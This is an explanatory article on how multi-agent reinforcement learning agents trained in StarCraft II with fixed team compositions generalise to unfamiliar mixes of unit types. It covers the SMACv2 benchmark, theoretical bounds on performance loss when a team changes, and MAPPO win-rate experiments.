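# Combinatorial generalisation in multi-agent reinforcement learning: agents facing unfamiliar mixes of teammates and enemies

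## What an ego agent is and why team composition changes what it should do

Combinatorial generalisation is the ability to cope with new arrangements of familiar parts. Someone who has learned to drive among cyclists on one street and among lorries on another can usually manage a street that has both. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error to act in a shared setting, the parts are mostly the kinds of teammates and enemies a learner has. A program that wins with one mix often starts losing when the mix changes, even if it has met every kind of teammate and enemy before. Researchers often study this failure in small simulated battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, where units have very different strengths and the experimenter can choose which ones fight together.

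### Learning to act in a team

In reinforcement learning an agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that reflects how well things are going. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Because an action can pay off much later, algorithms work with the return, a running total of future rewards:

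*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The algorithm estimates these values, usually with a neural network, from situations the agent has experienced, so its estimate for a situation unlike any of those is a guess.

The usual formal model for several agents is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the version given in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid et al., 2019), the world has a true state *s*. At each step, each of the *n* agents chooses an action, and these choices together form a joint action **u**. The world then moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, **u**), and the team receives a single reward *r*(*s*, **u**). No agent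 sees *s*. Agent *a* receives only a local observation, and its policy π*ᵃ* depends only on τ*ᵃ*, its history of observations and actions. Because the team shares one reward, an agent cannot tell from the reward alone whether its own actions or a teammate's earned it.

Training usually happens in simulation, where the learning algorithm can see the full state even though the agents cannot. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm uses the full state while it learns, and each finished policy then acts alone on its own history. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm of this kind, improves each policy in small steps by discouraging large changes in the probability of any action. During training, a second network, the critic, uses the full state to produce a value estimate that the team shares. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022)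 contrasts this with independent learning, in which each agent learns its own critic from its own history and treats everyone else as part of the environment. Both approaches produce policies that map one agent's history to that agent's next action.

### The ego agent

The ego agent is the one agent whose policy is under study. To see how its teammates become part of its environment, number the ego agent 1 and hold the policies of agents 2 to *n* fixed. The ego agent's own action then leads to a new state with probability

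*P*ₑ(*s*′ | *s*, *u*¹) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *u*¹, *u*², …, *uⁿ*) · π²(*u*² | τ²) ⋯ π*ⁿ*(*uⁿ* | τ*ⁿ*),

where the sum runs over everything the teammates might do. (Strictly, *s* now has to include the teammates' histories, because their choices depend on them.) The result is a problem with one decision-maker, whose environment has absorbed the rest of the team. The enemies were there from the start, since a fixed script controls them. *MA-JEPA* (2026), a method that trains agents with a learned model of their surroundings, gives a concrete reason why the sum matters: whether an enemy survives an attack depends on what the attacker's teammates do in the same instant, so the attacker's own action does not settle it.

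In the StarCraft experiments of *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) treat the state the ego agent faces as a combination of the unit types present in that battle. Replacing one teammate with a unit of another type therefore puts the ego agent in a different environment, even though the map, the rules and its own unit stay the same.

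The ego-agent view is a simplification, because a change of composition affects every member of the team at once. A team that trained together has usually settled into shared habits, and the new mix is unfamiliar to all of them. If a teammate plays badly in it, the ego agent's environment becomes even less familiar. A drop in the team's win rate therefore reflects many agents' difficulties together, and isolating one agent's contribution requires changing its policy while keeping the others fixed. Duan and colleagues do this by having a different model control one unit while MAPPO controls the rest.

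### StarCraft combat as a test

SMAC, a benchmark from Samvelyan and colleagues, consists of single StarCraft II fights, without buildings or an economy. A separate agent controls each unit on the learners' side. The game's built-in controller runs the entire enemy army from hand-written rules, at the game's "very difficult" setting, and sends its units to attack as soon as the fight begins. A fight ends when one side has no units left or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the learners. The default reward is based on damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for victory, and the main performance measure is the win rate.

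An agent sees only within a radius of nine around its unit. For each living teammate or enemy inside that circle, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type. (A shield absorbs damage before health does and grows back if the unit takes no new damage.) The agent also sees the latest actions of nearby teammates and some features of the terrain. It can't tell a teammate outside the circle from a dead one. On each turn the agent can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack a specific enemy within range.

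The armies in each SMAC scenario are fixed. In one scenario, two Stalkers and three Zealots always face an identical army. Ellis and colleagues found that agents therefore had little need for their observations. On several SMAC scenarios, including this one, a MAPPO policy that received only the time step and its own identity number did as well as one with full observations. Their replacement, SMACv2, draws a new team and new starting positions for every fight, with enemies sometimes mirroring the learners' positions and sometimes surrounding them.

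StarCraft II divides its units into three races that cannot share a team, and SMACv2 uses three unit types from each race. This is the Protoss set, which recurs throughout the research on team composition:

| Unit type | Role | Probability for each slot |
|---|---|---|
| Stalker | Shoots from a distance | 0.45 |
| Zealot | Fights at close quarters | 0.45 |
| Colossus | Powerful, strikes several ground units at once from a distance | 0.10 |

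Ellis and colleagues deliberately keep the Colossus rare because, they explain, a battle with many Colossi becomes a contest over who uses them better. The other two races each have a special unit at 10% as well. One is a healer that cannot attack, and the other is a creature that kills itself by exploding.

SMACv2 also makes the differences between types matter more. In SMAC, every unit could order an attack from a distance of six, and the game would move a melee unit such as a Zealot the rest of the way. SMACv2 uses each type's true attack range, with a minimum of two because fighting at actual melee range proved too hard. How an agent learns its own type depends on the configuration. *HiComm* (2026), a method for communication between agents, turns on an option that adds each agent's type to its observation as a one-hot label (a one in the position for that type and zeros elsewhere). Team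 size stays fixed in these scenarios, while the type in each slot changes from fight to fight. *MASTARS* (2026), a method for learning from recorded battles, uses SMACv2's random compositions to test robustness.

When the two sides have equal numbers, SMACv2 gives both the same composition. (In its uneven scenarios, such as 10 against 11, the enemy gets the same team plus extra units from the same draw.) An agent trained only in all-Stalker teams has therefore never fought alongside or against a Zealot. If it is then put in a team that includes one, it meets new teammates and new enemies at the same time, so a fall in its win rate could mean that it failed to cooperate with the friendly Zealot or that it failed to handle the hostile one. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to change one side's composition while keeping the other's fixed. SMACv2's software lets researchers write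 their own rules for drawing teams, but its standard equal-sized scenarios do not do this.

### One Stalker, several right answers

A unit's basic tactics depend on its attack range. Duan and colleagues compare a unit type with a range of 1 and one with a range of 6 (SMACv2's minimum would raise the 1 to 2). The short-range unit does best to approach before it attacks, because it can't do damage from afar. The long-range unit should attack from a distance and stay out of reach. Range isn't the only factor, though. If it were, an agent could choose its tactic from its own type and ignore the other units.

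In one SMAC scenario, three Stalkers face five Zealots, which are particularly effective against Stalkers. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the Stalkers can win only by kiting, which means drawing the Zealots into a chase, keeping far enough ahead to avoid most of the damage, and killing them one after another. They have to keep this up for most of the fight, at least 100 time steps.

In the scenario with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, the same Stalker again faces an approaching Zealot, but now it has allied Zealots that can meet the charge. If it runs across the map, they fight without its support, so it probably does better to stay behind them and shoot the enemies they are holding in place. Running would also gain it less, because the enemy Stalkers can shoot as far as it can. In an all-Stalker battle, leading the enemy on a long chase would gain nothing, because no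 enemy has a shorter range.

A Zealot's best move also depends on the enemies it faces. Against other Zealots, it makes sense to close in together and attack one enemy at a time. Against a Colossus, whose beam hits several units at once, a tight group is an easy target, so spreading out on the approach looks safer. Only the kiting scenario comes from Samvelyan and colleagues' account of what wins. The other cases are inferred from the units' ranges and weapons, and a good player might find exceptions.

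The ego agent's health, its type and its distance to the nearest enemy could be identical in all of these fights. The fights differ in the types of the other units. A policy trained only among units of the agent's own type never needed that information, so it had no opportunity to learn how to use it.

### Counting the teams

Ignoring order, a team with *n* slots and three unit types has (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 possible compositions. Five slots give 6 × 7 / 2 = 21. Only three are same-type teams (all Stalkers, all Zealots or all Colossi), whatever the team size. If each slot is drawn independently with the probabilities above, the probability of a same-type team is 2 × 0.45*ⁿ* + 0.10*ⁿ*.

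| Units per team | Possible compositions | Same-type compositions | Chance that a random team is same-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 41.5% |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 18.3% |
| 5 | 21 | 3 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 66 | 3 | 0.07% |

If agents train in same-type teams and are tested in random ones, 58.5% of the test fights with two units a side have a mix the agents never trained on. With five units a side, the figure is 96.3%. Part of any extra difficulty in the larger game therefore comes from the higher share of unfamiliar mixes, whether or not agents coordinate worse in bigger groups.

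If we count the ego agent's own unit separately from its teammates, a five-unit team gives 45 situations, because its unit can be any of three types and its four teammates can form any of 15 compositions. SMACv2 gives the enemy the same composition as the ego agent's team, so the enemy doesn't add to that number. If the two sides drew their teams separately, there would be 21 × 21 = 441 pairings of compositions, but the standard five-against-five scenario contains only the 21 matching ones.

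The 21 compositions are not equally common. The two most common, three Stalkers with two Zealots and two Stalkers with three Zealots, together make up about 37% of fights. The six compositions with three or more Colossi together make up less than 1%, so an agent could play them very badly with little effect on its average win rate.

### Four kinds of novelty

Researchers use "unseen" for several different changes, and results about one don't necessarily carry over to another. The usual test is zero-shot, meaning the agents get no practice in the new situation beforehand.

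Duan and colleagues call a situation out-of-combination when every unit type is familiar but the mix is new. They describe each state by a list of its basic elements, *z* = (*z*₁, …, *zₙ*), which in StarCraft are the unit types present. The set of test lists differs from the set of training lists, and the two may not overlap at all, but every element in a test list must have appeared somewhere in training. In their harder StarCraft test, agents train in same-type teams and then fight with any mix of Stalkers, Zealots and Colossi, which sharply reduces the win rate of MAPPO teams. The standard SMACv2 scenarios contain no such test. Their unit probabilities are the same in training and testing, so any composition that can come up in a test could also have come up in training. Measuring the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training compositions and on held-out ones,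 requires changing how the benchmark draws teams.

A new type of unit is a harder case. An agent trained only among Stalkers and Zealots that suddenly meets a Colossus has no experience of its range, toughness or damage. A one-hot label doesn't help, because it identifies the type without describing it, and the position reserved for the Colossus was zero throughout training. Duan and colleagues exclude this case from their definition. They regard generalisation to arbitrary new elements as intractable without extra assumptions, such as a way to measure how far a new state is from familiar ones, and acknowledge that their own model has difficulty with unseen elements.

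Team size can also change. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) uses StarCraft tasks with 5 against 5, 7 against 7 and 10 against 11 units. A policy trained only on 5 against 5 would face a new team size in the other two, and some networks could not accept the larger input because they have a fixed number of teammate slots. The tasks also vary in unit types, so a comparison between two of them can mix a change of size with a change of composition.

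The last kind is new behaviour, where the units are the same as before but act differently. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) studies it in the scenario with three Stalkers against five Zealots. Ad hoc teamwork means cooperation with partners one has not trained with. The study trains teammates with five different learning algorithms and then tests its agents with teammates they have not met. Every teammate is still a Stalker, but the teammates' policies, π² to π*ⁿ* in the equation for the ego agent's environment, have changed.

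The phrase "unseen unit types" causes the most confusion because in this literature it usually means unseen combinations of types that the agents did see in training. Ellis and colleagues similarly describe generalising to different unit types as a significant part of SMACv2's challenge, although each race has the same three types in training and testing. An agent that does well on SMACv2 has learned to handle many mixes of three familiar types, but this is no evidence that it could handle a fourth.

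## Mathematical limits on carrying a policy over to a new team

An agent that has met every unit type separately knows something about how each one behaves. That may not be enough in a mixed team, because training with one type at a time cannot by itself show how the types affect one another. Theorists have therefore added assumptions about how abilities combine and worked out how much performance a team could lose if those assumptions hold.

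### The formal definition

Duan and colleagues call the list of unit types in a state its latent vector, *z*. A rendering function combines this vector with each unit's attributes, such as its position, to produce the state. Two states with the same units in different positions therefore share a latent vector.

The support of a probability distribution *p* over latent vectors is the set of vectors that can occur:

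supp *P* = {*z* : *p*(*z*) > 0}.

Unlike an ordinary distribution shift, which changes only how often each vector occurs, an out-of-combination test changes the support, the set of vectors that can occur. Every element of a test vector must still appear in some training vector.

Suppose agents train on teams AAA, BBB and CCC and are tested on team ABC. The training and test supports do not overlap, but both are built from the elements A, B and C, so the test is out-of-combination. A test on ABD would violate the constraint, and so would a test on ABC after training on only AAA and BBB. More training fights or more exploration would not bring ABC into the training support, because no action can change a unit's type, for example from Stalker to Zealot.

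The constraint pools all positions in the vector. Duan and colleagues adapted it from a stricter condition in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023), which applies to each position separately. Under the pooled version, training on AB alone would cover a test on BA, even though neither position has held the type it holds in the test. Same-type training avoids this problem because every position has held every type.

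### Two worlds that look the same in training

Training on every element is still not enough to guarantee generalisation to new combinations. In a one-step fight, for example, a pair of agents either stays together or splits up. In World 1, staying together is always right. In World 2, A's weapon harms any B standing next to A, so a mixed pair should split up.

| Team | World 1: together | World 1: apart | World 2: together | World 2: apart |
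|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BB | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A learner that trains on AA and BB gets the same distribution of data in both worlds, so it learns the same policy for AB in both. If that policy keeps the pair together with probability *q*, it earns *q* on average in World 1 and 1 − *q* in World 2. In at least one world, it therefore loses half or more of the available reward, regardless of training time or network size. A learner that always keeps the pair together earns the full reward in World 1, but it has no basis in its training data for preferring that choice.

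The same gap appears outside reinforcement learning. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes language models that have encountered two requirements separately but never together. Their success on the combination depends on whether training can recover the hidden modules behind the separate cases.

Wiedemer and colleagues used images to study what extra knowledge would be enough for a model to generalise to new combinations. They write an output as *C*(φ₁(*z*₁), …, φ*ₖ*(*zₖ*)), where each φ produces one component and the composition function *C* puts the components together. They prove that if a model has the correct *C* and the training data cover each component thoroughly enough, a perfect fit on the training data carries over to new combinations.

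The experiment used pictures of two small coloured shapes. During training, one shape stayed in one or two basic configurations while the other varied. An ordinary network scored an R² of 0.95 on familiar kinds of picture but −0.50 across all combinations (1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than always predicting the average picture). A network with the composition step built in scored 0.95 across all combinations. Even that network's score fell to 0.59 when the two shapes were always nearly alike in training, because one kept hiding part of the other. Same-type teams are an extreme case of this similarity, since every slot always holds the same type.

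Even if the two agents' contributions to the reward add up, the rewards for pairs AA and BB do not determine the reward for AB. Suppose a pair's reward is φ₁ of the first agent's type plus φ₂ of the second's. Raising φ₁(A) by 1 and lowering φ₂(A) by 1 leaves the rewards for AA and BB unchanged but raises the reward for AB by 1. If the two agents are interchangeable, however, φ₁ equals φ₂ and the reward for AB is the average of those for AA and BB.

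### A model in which abilities average out

Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, make an assumption of this kind about whole environments. Each agent *i* has a capability vector *cᵢ* with *d* entries, none negative, that sum to 1. With three unit types in one-hot form, a Stalker is (1, 0, 0) and a Zealot is (0, 1, 0). Each agent also has an influence weight *aᵢ*, its share in determining what happens, and these weights sum to 1 across the team. For a team *T*,

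*R*_T(*s*) = Σ *aᵢ* ⟨*cᵢ*, *W*_R *s*⟩

*P*_T(*s*′ | *s*, **u**) = Σ *aᵢ* ⟨*cᵢ*, *W*_P(*s*′, *s*, **u**)⟩,

where the angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add". The list *W*_R *s* contains what each capability earns in state *s*, and *W*_P contains the probability that each capability gives to the next state *s*′.

Both formulas are linear, so a team affects them only through its weighted average capability, Σ *aᵢcᵢ*. A Stalker and a Zealot with equal influence average (½, ½, 0), so at every step their reward and transition probabilities are halfway between those of an all-Stalker team and an all-Zealot team.

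In such a world, a learner that knows the weights and has accurately learned the rewards and transitions for the same-type teams AAA, BBB and CCC can average them to get those for ABC, then plan for that team without having seen it. In the two-agent example, World 1 is the one that follows the averaging rule.

### What a change of team can cost

Mahajan and colleagues bound the cost of a change without asking how the agents learn. Their analysis assumes that the agents can see the full state, or at least work it out from their observations. Write *V*(X) for the expected return of team X under its best policy. Theorem 1 compares two teams:

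|*V*(X) − *V*(Y)| ≤ *K*Ψ, where *K* = (*s*ₘₐₓ + γ*dV*ₘᵢ𝒹) / (γ(1 − γ)).

Here *s*ₘₐₓ is the largest total that the entries of *W*_R *s* reach in any state, and *V*ₘᵢ𝒹 is half the highest value that team Y can have in any state. Ψ measures how different the teams are:

Ψ = |Σ *aᵢ*ˣ(*cᵢ*ˣ − *cᵢ*ʸ)|∞ + |Σ (*aᵢ*ˣ − *aᵢ*ʸ)*cᵢ*ʸ|∞,

where |·|∞ picks out the largest entry, ignoring its sign. The first term covers changes in the agents' abilities and the second covers changes in their influence. If influence stays the same, Ψ is the largest gap in any one entry between the two average capability vectors.

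The proof compares the two teams one decision at a time. Let *Q*(*s*, **u**) be the return a team can expect if it takes joint action **u** in state *s* and plays perfectly afterwards, and let Δ be the largest gap in *Q* between the teams. Their immediate rewards differ by at most some amount ε_R. Their prospects after that differ for two reasons. They may value the same next state differently, which adds at most Δ, and they may reach next states with different probabilities. If those probabilities change by ε_P in total, this adds at most ε_P*V*ₘᵢ𝒹. (Team Y's values lie between 0 and 2*V*ₘᵢ𝒹, so none is further than *V*ₘᵢ𝒹 from the midpoint. Measuring from the midpoint is harmless because both sets of probabilities sum to 1.) The next state comes one step later, so its effects get discounted:

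Δ ≤ ε_R + γ(Δ + ε_P*V*ₘᵢ𝒹), and therefore Δ ≤ (ε_R + γε_P*V*ₘᵢ𝒹) / (1 − γ).

Linearity then gives ε_R ≤ *s*ₘₐₓΨ and ε_P ≤ *d*Ψ. The remaining 1/γ in *K* comes from an imaginary starting state that Mahajan and colleagues add at the end.

The other results for the linear model follow from the same argument:

| Situation | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Team X uses team Y's best policy (Theorem 2): loss compared with X's own best | 2*K*Ψ |
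| A new team copies the best policy of the nearest training team (Corollary 2.1): loss | 2*K* × distance to that team |
| Agent *n* leaves and the others take over its influence (Theorem 3): change in best value | *K* × *aₙ* × largest gap between *cₙ* and the average of the rest |
| Agents misjudge each capability entry by up to ε (Theorem 5): loss | 2*K*ε |

Theorem 2 has a factor of 2 because its proof first compares team X's best value with team Y's, then compares the value of Y's policy in team Y with its value in team X.

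In Theorem 3, the limit on the change in performance is zero if the departing agent matches the average of the others. Oddly, this implies that four Stalkers would do exactly as well as five against the same enemy. The model can't represent the advantage of having more agents because its weights always sum to 1.

### Putting numbers into the bounds

Take a discount of 0.9, three one-hot unit types, *s*ₘₐₓ = 1 and *V*ₘᵢ𝒹 = 5. Then

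*K* = (1 + 0.9 × 3 × 5) / (0.9 × 0.1) = 14.5 / 0.09 ≈ 161.

Swapping one of four equally influential agents for another type makes Ψ equal to 0.25, so the best values of the two teams differ by at most 40. But rewards of at most 1 per step add up to at most 10 at this discount, so the bound is uninformative. It is loose partly because the derivation adds an imaginary starting state, which is unnecessary because the two teams start from the same distribution and Δ already limits the difference between them. Leaving that step out lowers *K* to 145, which still leaves the bound far above 10.

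Theorem 1 becomes informative when Ψ falls below 10/161, or about 0.062. In a team of four, this allows the new agent to differ from the old one by just under 0.25 in any capability. That might describe a slightly weaker unit, but a complete change of type is a difference of 1. For a complete change, Theorem 1 gives a limit below the maximum loss of 10 only in teams of at least 17 equal agents, and Theorem 2 only in teams of at least 33. To guarantee that a transferred policy loses no more than 1, Ψ would have to be at most about 0.003.

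The bound is even looser when agents train in same-type teams and are tested in a mixed one. The average capability of ABC is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which is ⅔ away from each of AAA, BBB and CCC. Corollary 2.1 therefore limits the loss to 215, although the maximum possible loss is again 10. In the linear model, a learner could work out the ABC environment exactly by combining what it learned from all three training teams, but the corollary only bounds the loss of a policy that copies whatever was best for the nearest one.

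### What averaging leaves out

The linear model is useful because it makes mixed teams predictable, but this means it cannot represent synergy. Suppose that in some state a team of fighters earns 0.6 per step and a team of healers, who cannot attack, earns nothing. Under the model, three fighters and a healer with equal influence must earn 0.45. In a real fight, the healer might keep the others alive long enough for the mixed team to earn more than four fighters would.

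The restriction applies to each time step separately, so a mixed team can still beat both same-type teams over a longer period. For example, if only type A can move the team to a rich area and only type B can earn anything there, AA and BB both earn nothing, while AB eventually gets there and then earns half of what B's ability is worth. However, the model cannot represent an effect that needs both types in the same step. Mahajan and colleagues' own predator-prey game has such an effect, because a capture succeeds only if the attackers' combined strength reaches a threshold.

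Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) prove a related result in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* for agents with equal abilities that may behave differently. If agents can divide their effort freely and each task's score is the average effort they put into it, specialisation is never rewarded, whatever rule combines the task scores. For example, when two agents work on two tasks and the team earns the lower task score, specialists and agents that split their effort evenly both earn ½. If each task's score is instead the highest effort any agent puts into it, specialists earn 1 and agents that split their effort evenly still earn ½.

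Theorem 4 of Mahajan and colleagues allows small departures from linearity, but these raise the limit. With the numbers above, a departure of 0.1 in rewards raises it by 2.2, and a total departure of 0.1 in transition probabilities across all next states raises it by 10, which is the whole range of possible values.

Theorem 6 drops linearity for rewards and holds transitions fixed. It asks only that rewards be Lipschitz, meaning that a change of size *x* in agent *i*'s capabilities changes the capability-dependent part of the reward by at most *Lᵢx*. The limit becomes

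*s*ₘₐₓ Σ *Lᵢ*|*cᵢ*ˣ − *cᵢ*ʸ|∞ / (γ(1 − γ)).

This condition is a real restriction for a continuous ability such as accuracy, but it rules out almost nothing for one-hot types. Any two one-hot types are a distance of 1 apart, so *L* = 1 already lets a single swap take that part of the reward from its minimum to its maximum. The condition then permits any synergy, and the limit for one swap is 11.1, just above the maximum of 10.

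For rewards in general, Mahajan and colleagues consider sums of products of up to *k* capability factors. If one agent's capabilities change by δ, their limit on the change in reward grows in proportion to δ*k*2*ᵏ*. The exact multiplier in their sum is (*k* − 1)2*ᵏ* + 1, which is 1 for *k* = 1, 17 for *k* = 3 and 9,217 for *k* = 10. Larger teams allow more products, but the multiplier does not depend on team size, so it probably understates the possible change. They acknowledge that an upper limit does not prove that rewards change this much, but the limit fits their intuition that generalisation is hardest when only the right combination of abilities is rewarded.

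### The fruit-foraging test

Mahajan and colleagues checked three of the theorems in a simple game where four agents forage on an 8 × 8 grid with four types of fruit tree. Each agent's capability vector lists how much each fruit is worth to it. They trained the agents for a million steps with QMIX, an algorithm that learns a value for each agent and combines these into a team value, and compared average test returns with the theoretical limits.

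The agents of team X mostly valued the third and fourth fruits, and those of team Y mostly valued the first two. The difference between the teams' returns settled quickly and stayed well within the limit of Theorem 1. When team X used team Y's policy, the loss varied during training, perhaps because that policy was becoming more specialised, but it stayed close to the limit of Theorem 2. To test Theorem 3, the only agent that valued the fourth fruit was removed from a third team, and the limit again held and fitted the results well.

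This is an easy test because, as Mahajan and colleagues describe the game, capabilities change the value of the fruit but not how the agents or the grid behave. The transition term, which supplies 13.5 of the 14.5 in the worked example, may therefore have contributed nothing here. The returns also came from trained policies, which may not be optimal.

The capability vectors also break the theory's rule that each agent's entries must add up to 1. In teams X and Y, they add up to between 1.45 and 3.55. With equal influence, the two teams' average vectors differ by 1.6 in one entry, although valid capability vectors can differ by at most 1. The test therefore shows that the reward part of the argument works on a small problem, but it provides little evidence about battles in which a new unit changes what happens next.

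### Tighter bounds and other guarantees

Much of the looseness comes from an old way of adding up errors. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compare one policy in two environments that have slightly different rewards and transitions. Traditional proofs let the transitions misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two environments still have in common. If the transition probabilities differ by at most ε_P in total, at least (1 − ε_P/2)*ᵗ* of the probability still overlaps after *t* steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, the values then differ by at most

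1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2)).

This can never exceed the maximum value. It also limits the gap between two teams' best values, and doubling it limits the loss from a transferred policy. In the linear model, swapping one of *n* equal agents changes the reward by at most 1/*n* and moves at most 1/*n* of the probability, so ε_P is 2/*n*. At a discount of 0.9, with a maximum value of 10, the two approaches compare as follows:

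| Agents in the team | Best values: Mahajan and colleagues | Best values: Lobel and Parr | Transferred policy: Mahajan and colleagues | Transferred policy: Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 7.7 | 80.6 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 5.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 3.4 |

For a transferred policy, the tighter method gives an informative guarantee with at least 12 agents instead of 33, which still excludes the usual StarCraft teams of five or ten. There is little room for further tightening. Lobel and Parr construct two environments whose values differ by exactly the amount in their formula, so the bound for a single policy in two environments cannot be improved using only ε_R and ε_P. The doubled bound for transferred policies might be loose, but a much better guarantee would probably need more knowledge of the task.

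*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer multi-agent bound with the same structure. The loss on a new task is at most the training error plus 2*L* times the distance to the nearest training task, where *L* is how fast a policy's value can change with that distance. The paper suggests a distance that combines differences in rewards and transitions. With that distance, the standard argument gives *L* = 10 at a discount of 0.9, and swapping one of four agents is a distance of 2.5, so the bound is 50 plus the training error.

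Hidaoui and colleagues warn that the smoothness assumption may fail when tasks are combinatorial and change abruptly from one to the next. They can't calculate the distance between tasks directly, so their experiments use hand-made task descriptions instead. Adding varied training tasks shortens the distance from a new task to the nearest training task, but this helps only if the distance reflects what matters in the fight.

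Stronger results exist for abilities that vary smoothly. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses a linear approximation around a known environment to predict one with different parameters. The limit on the error in predicted rewards grows with the square of the change in parameters. This method could suit differences in health or speed, but not the difference between a Stalker and a Zealot, because there is no series of intermediate units between them.

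Guarantees can also come from sampling. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated trials on individual tasks with a statistical argument that extends the results to new tasks, and obtains useful guarantees from realistic amounts of data. The new tasks must come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. An approach like this could suit SMACv2's random teams, but if training used only same-type teams, the guarantee would not cover mixed teams, which have probability zero under the training distribution.

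An established method lets a single agent recombine stored policies to suit a new objective, and guarantees that the result is never worse than the best of them. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, prove that this guarantee can fail when each member of a team recombines its own policies. The team can do worse than every joint policy in the library, even if each agent's reward depends only on its own action. Each agent's stored estimates rest on the assumption that its teammates still follow their old policies. When the teammates also recombine theirs, the agent's environment changes and its estimates become outdated.

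Zhao and Li measured the effect with two agents on a 5 × 5 grid. Independent recombination earned 38.8 when the agents could not collide and 7.1 when they always collided if they headed for the same cell. Switching the whole team to one stored joint policy at a time earned about 31 in both cases. Switching this way is always safe, but like the nearest-team policy in Corollary 2.1, it cannot give different agents parts of different stored solutions. Independent recombination is safe if the agents' separate choices add up to the best joint action and their stored estimates stay correct. The estimates will often become wrong when units block, shield and shoot one another. The experiments changed the agents' objectives but not their types, so they apply to mixed teams only by analogy.

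A policy may still do well with a new team even when these bounds are large or fail. *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (2026) constructs a family of environments whose transition probabilities jump abruptly and, at the extremes, differ as much as possible. Yet the paper's measure of the difference that matters for transfer is zero throughout the family. Two battles can likewise unfold very differently and still call for the same tactics.

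## What happens when agents trained in same-type teams meet mixed ones

The bounds for a changed team are too loose to predict how much performance a real team will lose. Duan and colleagues measured this loss in StarCraft II, using Stalkers, Zealots and Colossi. With five units a side, MAPPO agents that had trained only in same-type teams won 58% of their fights in such teams but only 26% in random ones. The drop is far too large to be due to chance. They attribute it to unreliable value estimates, but this explanation fits their results poorly.

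### Two ways to divide the teams

In what Duan and colleagues call the hard split, agents train in same-type teams and then fight in teams of any composition without further training. In the simple split, they train in random teams and then fight in same-type ones. Duan and colleagues ran both splits with two, three and five units a side, using three random seeds and 100 rounds. MAPPO controlled every unit on the learners' side. The agents could see the types of the units around them, so they had the information to notice a new mix.

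The simple split may not contain any new teams. Random draws sometimes produce same-type teams, and Duan and colleagues describe the training and test supports in this split as overlapping, which implies that they left those teams in the training set. If so, the test teams are rare in training, and some are extremely rare. A team of five Colossi comes up about once in 100,000 random draws.

These are MAPPO's win rates:

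| Units per side | Trained same-type, tested same-type | Trained same-type, tested random (hard) | Trained random, tested random | Trained random, tested same-type (simple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

### How large the fall is

On the hard split, the win rate falls by 20 percentage points with two units a side, 21 with three and 32 with five. Those falls are 31%, 33% and 55% of the initial win rate. Duan and colleagues also give 55.2% for five units, but 50% for three. They seem to have divided the 21-point fall by the final win rate, 0.42, instead of the initial one, 0.63.

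Both measures compare different kinds of fight, so a lower win rate in random fights could simply mean that those fights are harder. A fairer comparison is with MAPPO agents that trained in random teams, because both groups then face the same fights. The win rate of agents trained in same-type teams is 18 points lower than theirs with two units a side, 16 points lower with three and 38 points lower with five. At every team size, the agents that trained in random teams won more often in random teams than in same-type ones, so random fights are not harder for agents that have practised them.

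Win rates fall much less on the simple split, by 5, 6 and 10 points. If each seed played 100 rounds, chance alone would give each win rate a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two win rates a standard error of about 4. The 6-point fall with three units could therefore be luck, but the falls on the hard split are too large for chance to explain. Results also vary between training runs, and three seeds give only a rough estimate of that variation. Duan and colleagues label their error figures as standard errors, but Duan (2025) calculates them with a standard-deviation function in *Toward Fast and Generalizable Decision-Making with Diffusion Models*, a master's thesis that includes the same experiments. For one of the two-a-side scores, the reported spread across seeds is zero.

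Duan and colleagues also tested what happens when one member of the team acts at random. The other members are still MAPPO agents.

| Units per side | Same-type training and test: full MAPPO team | Same-type training and test: one random agent | Hard split: full MAPPO team | Hard split: one random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

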